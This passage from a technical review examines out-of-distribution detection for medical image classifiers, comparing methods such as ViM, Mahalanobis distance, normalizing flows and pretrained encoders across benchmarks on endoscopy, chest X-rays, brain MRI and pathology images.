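The classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar instruments than familiar ones. When it labelled an instrument "Grasper", its average probability was 79.1% on familiar images and 94.0% on robotic instruments from the pig-kidney operations. The embeddings of the robotic instruments mostly lay near the Grasper class, as if the classifier used that class for tools that fitted none of the others. Detectors based on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of only 33.7% on these images, so they usually ranked the robotic instruments as more familiar than the familiar ones.

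Medium smoke caused a different problem. It is often faint and confined to parts of the picture without an instrument, so the classifier can ignore it. The embedding then contains little information about the smoke that a detector could use. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that smoke would affect the embedding more if the task were to identify organs, since smoke could hide them.

Energy had an AUROC of 23.7% on medium smoke. This also weakened ViM, which adds energy to the residual. The residual alone averaged only 57.1% across medium and heavy smoke, below ViM's 72.4%. It therefore isn't reliable for detecting smoke in general, although the paper describes it as robust on medium smoke.

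### Unseen diseases in the earlier benchmark

In 2020, Cao and colleagues found that new diseases were the hardest to detect. Their benchmark covered frontal and side-view chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. It included three kinds of unfamiliar images: unrelated images, such as a photograph or an X-ray of a hand; incorrectly prepared images, such as a chest X-ray from the side; and correctly prepared images of diseases missing from the training data.

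For the chest X-rays, the team trained classifiers on ten findings and held out four others: an enlarged heart, a nodule, a mass and a collapsed lung. The held-out images came from the same collections as the training images, so detectors couldn't rely on a change of hospital. Many detectors worked on unrelated and badly prepared X-rays, but none was significantly more accurate than guessing on the held-out findings across all the repeated trials.

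The tuning was also stricter than in OpenMIBOOD. The researchers tuned each detector on one of the held-out findings and tested it on the other three, so a detector tuned on nodules might be tested on collapsed lungs.

Cao and colleagues also compared autoencoders with diagnostic classifiers for detecting unfamiliar images. The three best detectors based on a diagnostic classifier were more accurate than every detector based on an autoencoder or a similar model, except on retinal photographs. The best detector overall was a simple in-or-out classifier that used the diagnostic network's features and was trained with labelled examples of unfamiliar images. In additional tests, the gap between the leading methods closed quickly as the number of example collections grew. The comparison favours discriminative embeddings, but it covers only fairly early autoencoders, and no embedding solved the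 problem of detecting unseen chest diseases.

Six years later, researchers have better detection scores and far more medical test data. OpenMIBOOD leaves out the everyday photographs that made up much of the earlier test, uses several near-OOD collections per benchmark, and treats a new scanner separately from a new disease. It also includes ViM and other scores introduced after 2020. Yet its hardest histology set, like the held-out X-rays, shows an unfamiliar disease imaged with familiar equipment.

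In both benchmarks, results on photographs were also a poor guide to results on medical images. Cao and colleagues reported that their best methods were almost the opposite of those in an earlier study of natural images, even though both studies used the same code for the methods they shared. They attributed the reversal to the data and tasks.

### A normalizing flow on classifier features

A more flexible density model can improve average performance without fixing this weakness. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) took features from all five stages of a ResNet-18 classifier. They averaged each feature map over the image, joined the results into one vector, scaled it to unit length and trained a RealNVP flow on the vectors of familiar images. The classifier stays unchanged, which is convenient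 if a regulator has approved that version.

In one test on MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images, the classifier recognised 11 organs in horizontal CT slices. The flow had an AUROC of 93.8%, against 88.1% for ViM, 85.5% for softmax confidence and 64.7% for Mahalanobis distance. It separated tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal photographs and blood cells perfectly from the horizontal CT slices. CT slices in the other two directions were harder to separate, with AUROCs of 78.2% and 85.8%.

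Softmax beat Mahalanobis distance by 21 points in this test, the reverse of the pattern in OpenMIBOOD. Scores based on the embedding therefore don't always work better on medical images. The number of classes can't explain the difference by itself, since Mahalanobis distance did better with the endoscopy classifier, which also had 11 classes.

For a more realistic test, Lotfi and colleagues built MedOOD from public collections. Its classifier uses brain MRI to distinguish glioblastomas, an aggressive brain tumour, from lower-grade tumours. The flow reached an overall AUROC of 84.6%, compared with 80.9% for Mahalanobis distance, 80.7% for ViM and 46.6% for softmax, but to catch 95% of all unfamiliar scans it had to flag 67.7% of the familiar ones. Its results varied widely depending on how the unfamiliar scans differed from the familiar ones.

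| What changed | Average AUROC | Individual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Organ | 100% | Abdomen 100%, lower spine 100% |
| Imaging technique | 94.4% | CT 99.1%, MRI with contrast agent 96.4%, another MRI setting 87.8% |
| Image quality or preparation | 91.0% | Motion 100%, noise 100%, altered contrast 78.2%, low resolution 61.6% |
| Patient group | 70.3% | Children 80.5%, patients in sub-Saharan Africa 60.1% |
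| Diagnosis | 68.4% | Multiple sclerosis 84.6%, epilepsy surgery 67.2%, healthy adults 62.7%, stroke 59.0% |

The flow detected changes that a radiographer could usually see at a glance. It barely detected strokes, or healthy brains given to a classifier that can only choose between two kinds of tumour. The African scans were not easy to detect either, although they were typically of lower quality and showed more advanced disease. The flow also did poorly on images with artificially lowered resolution, which suggests that the features respond only weakly to a loss of detail.

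The stroke result of 59.0% is far lower than ViM's on the OpenMIBOOD brain benchmark, although both studies used stroke scans from the same public collection, ATLAS. ViM's 98.4% on that benchmark is an average over strokes, tumours and CT, so its AUROC for strokes must have been at least 95.2%. The studies used different classifiers, scores and scan preparation, and they also chose different familiar images. Lotfi and colleagues trained on scans from many centres and counted as familiar 80 scans from a Bern hospital that had supplied no training images. A detector that reacted to an unfamiliar hospital would therefore raise the scores of some familiar scans too, which makes 59.0% the more believable guide to how well detectors recognise the disease itself.

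It isn't clear how much of the flow's advantage comes from the flow itself, because it also received features from earlier stages of the network, while ViM and the ordinary Mahalanobis score use only features from the end. When the team varied the number of stages, using all five gave the best overall result, which is consistent with how well early layers worked in the Mahalanobis ensemble. But for new diagnoses and patient groups, the last two stages worked best.

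Lotfi and colleagues trained the flow only on familiar images, but they used unfamiliar ones to choose which version of the trained flow to keep. These were breast ultrasound images for the organ classifier and MRI scans made with another setting for the brain classifier. This reveals much less about the test collections than tuning on them would, but the method still uses some OOD examples.

### Why no single layer suits every image

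The layer that best detects one unfamiliar feature can be poor at detecting another. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They then added a grey square or a white ring at a random position in the test images and measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network.

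Larger squares were easier to detect, and earlier layers detected squares better than later ones. The final hidden layer, where researchers usually measure the distance, did poorly. The ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. Layer weights that suited the square worsened detection of the ring, and vice versa. Learning one fixed set of weights, as the multi-layer ensemble does, therefore tunes a detector to the artefacts in its examples at the expense of others.

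The researchers confirmed this with real X-rays. They labelled pacemakers and other devices by hand in half of the frontal images in CheXpert, a large public collection. They then trained classifiers to recognise fluid around the lungs. In one test, the training images contained no devices and the unfamiliar images showed pacemakers. In the other, the training images came only from men and the unfamiliar ones from women, again without devices. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-18.

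| Novelty score | Pacemakers | Women's X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, final hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, sum over layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| Mahalanobis, sum without the final hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Leaving out the final hidden layer improved the sum by 6 to 7 points. The best single layer did even better, but it differed between tests, and identifying it required the unfamiliar images. On VGG-16, a second network, the distance at the best layer was again about 20 points better than at the final hidden layer.

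These results help explain why the last embedding is a risky default for medical images. A classifier can detect fluid around the lungs without carrying information about a pacemaker through to its output. However, the best layer can still be late in the network. For pacemakers in ResNet-18, it was in the last of the network's four main parts, shortly before the final hidden layer.

Anthony and Kamnitsas propose running four detectors, one for each part of the network. Each adds up the Mahalanobis distances in its part after putting them on a common scale:

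S_b(x) = Σ (M_l(x) − m_l) / s_l, summed over the layers l in part b

Here m_l and s_l are the mean and standard deviation of the distance at layer l among the training images. Without this scaling, a layer with large distances could dominate the sum. The system flags an image if any of the four scores passes its threshold, so a pacemaker visible at only one depth can still trigger an alarm.

Flagging an image whenever any of the four detectors does causes more false alarms unless the thresholds are stricter. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images and their errors were independent, the system would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Keeping the total at 5% would require each detector to flag only about 1.3%. Errors at neighbouring depths probably overlap, so the real figures would be less extreme.

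With thresholds chosen for the two tests together, the four detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unfamiliar images flagged and the share of familiar images accepted. A single score that gave equal weight to every layer except the final hidden one reached 67.6%, and a version with optimised weights reached 68.1%. The search for thresholds used the unfamiliar images, so Anthony and Kamnitsas present the result as what such a system could achieve in principle. Setting four thresholds from familiar images alone remains a practical problem.

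### Encoders trained on medical images

A hospital can take embeddings from a frozen encoder trained without labels on a broad collection of medical images, instead of from its diagnostic classifier. Ding and colleagues tested this on PatchCamelyon, a set of small tissue patches from lymph nodes. They treated patches without a tumour as familiar and patches with a tumour as unfamiliar, so their experiment tested medical anomaly detection rather than a diagnostic classifier.

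The table compares two encoders trained on pathology images, UNI and the smaller Pathology-SSL, with DINO, which was trained on ImageNet photographs. Each entry gives the AUROC, followed by the FPR95.

| Novelty score | UNI | Pathology-SSL | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 88.4% / 50.7% | 85.3% / 55.5% | 60.8% / 98.2% |
| Residual | 89.1% / 48.1% | 75.8% / 86.6% | 61.1% / 97.7% |
| Diffusion model on embeddings | 89.4% / 45.3% | 81.5% / 68.5% | 61.3% / 96.7% |

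With the nearest-neighbour score, switching the encoder from DINO to UNI raised the AUROC by almost 28 points. On UNI's embeddings, the three scores had AUROCs within about one point of each other. These results agree with the tests on photographs, where the encoder usually mattered more than the score.

UNI's lead over DINO could come partly from its larger size. But Pathology-SSL also led DINO, by 24 points with nearest neighbours, even though it is smaller and its embeddings have half as many entries. The most likely reason is that it was trained on medical images, although the training recipes may differ too.

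Even the best combination in the table accepted 45% of tumour patches at the usual threshold, and DINO's FPR95 was slightly worse than random scoring. Both pathology encoders had probably seen many tumours during pretraining, since one of Pathology-SSL's sources is a cancer archive and UNI was trained on a broad collection of tissue. The encoders may therefore have learned features that distinguish tumours, even though the detector's familiar set contained no tumours. A disease absent from the pretraining images could be harder to detect.

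In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of training an encoder without labels. They trained an encoder on each of 11 MedMNIST datasets, which include CT, X-rays, tissue slides and retinal photographs, and treated the other ten as out-of-distribution. This gives 110 tests per method. They scored novelty with Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the average AUROC for a ResNet-50 initialized with random weights.

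| Kind of training | Methods and average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | NNCLR 93%, MoCo v3 91%, SimCLR 89% |
| Keeping embedding entries varied and uncorrelated | VICReg 90%, Barlow Twins 88% |
| Self-distillation | DINO 89%, BYOL 85% |
| Matching similarities between images | ReSSL 86% |

Contrastive methods averaged 91%, against about 88% for the other five, a modest lead with overlapping ranges. All eight methods are discriminative, so the study can't show how a masked autoencoder or another reconstructive method would do on medical images. Many of the tests are also easy in principle. An encoder trained on retinal photographs, for example, has to recognise that a blood cell or a chest X-ray is different.

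ResNet-50 usually classified familiar images better than a small vision transformer, but the transformer detected unfamiliar datasets better with all eight training methods. A hospital that chose its network by diagnostic accuracy alone could therefore end up with the weaker detector.

Starting from ImageNet weights improved classification but had mixed effects on detection. It tended to help detection on small medical datasets, such as the breast, retina and skin collections. On larger datasets, several methods detected unfamiliar images better after starting from random weights. Bundele and colleagues call some differences between labelled and label-free ImageNet pretraining significant, but the 95% intervals they report for those differences all include zero.

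Variety in the training images had a clearer effect. An encoder trained on a mixture of CT slices, colon tissue and chest X-rays detected unfamiliar datasets better in most tests than encoders trained on only one of those sources. A mixture of three sets of CT slices, cut in different directions, made detection worse in most tests, although it helped classification. Training on different kinds of medical image, unlike training on a narrow collection, encourages an encoder to learn features that distinguish one kind from another.

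Another approach to breadth is to use vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested seven such medical models on both new content and changes in image quality or technique. These models, like CLIP, use short class descriptions. The researchers added more detailed ones that cover the organ, the imaging technique and the appearance of the disease. A language model wrote the added descriptions and clinicians checked them.

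Ju and colleagues report that the fuller descriptions improved detection, most consistently for covariate-shifted images. Detection did not improve for every model and test, and some versions became worse at recognising everyday photographs. The researchers attribute this to the models' specialised medical training. A hospital can tolerate this weakness because a simpler detector can catch such photographs.
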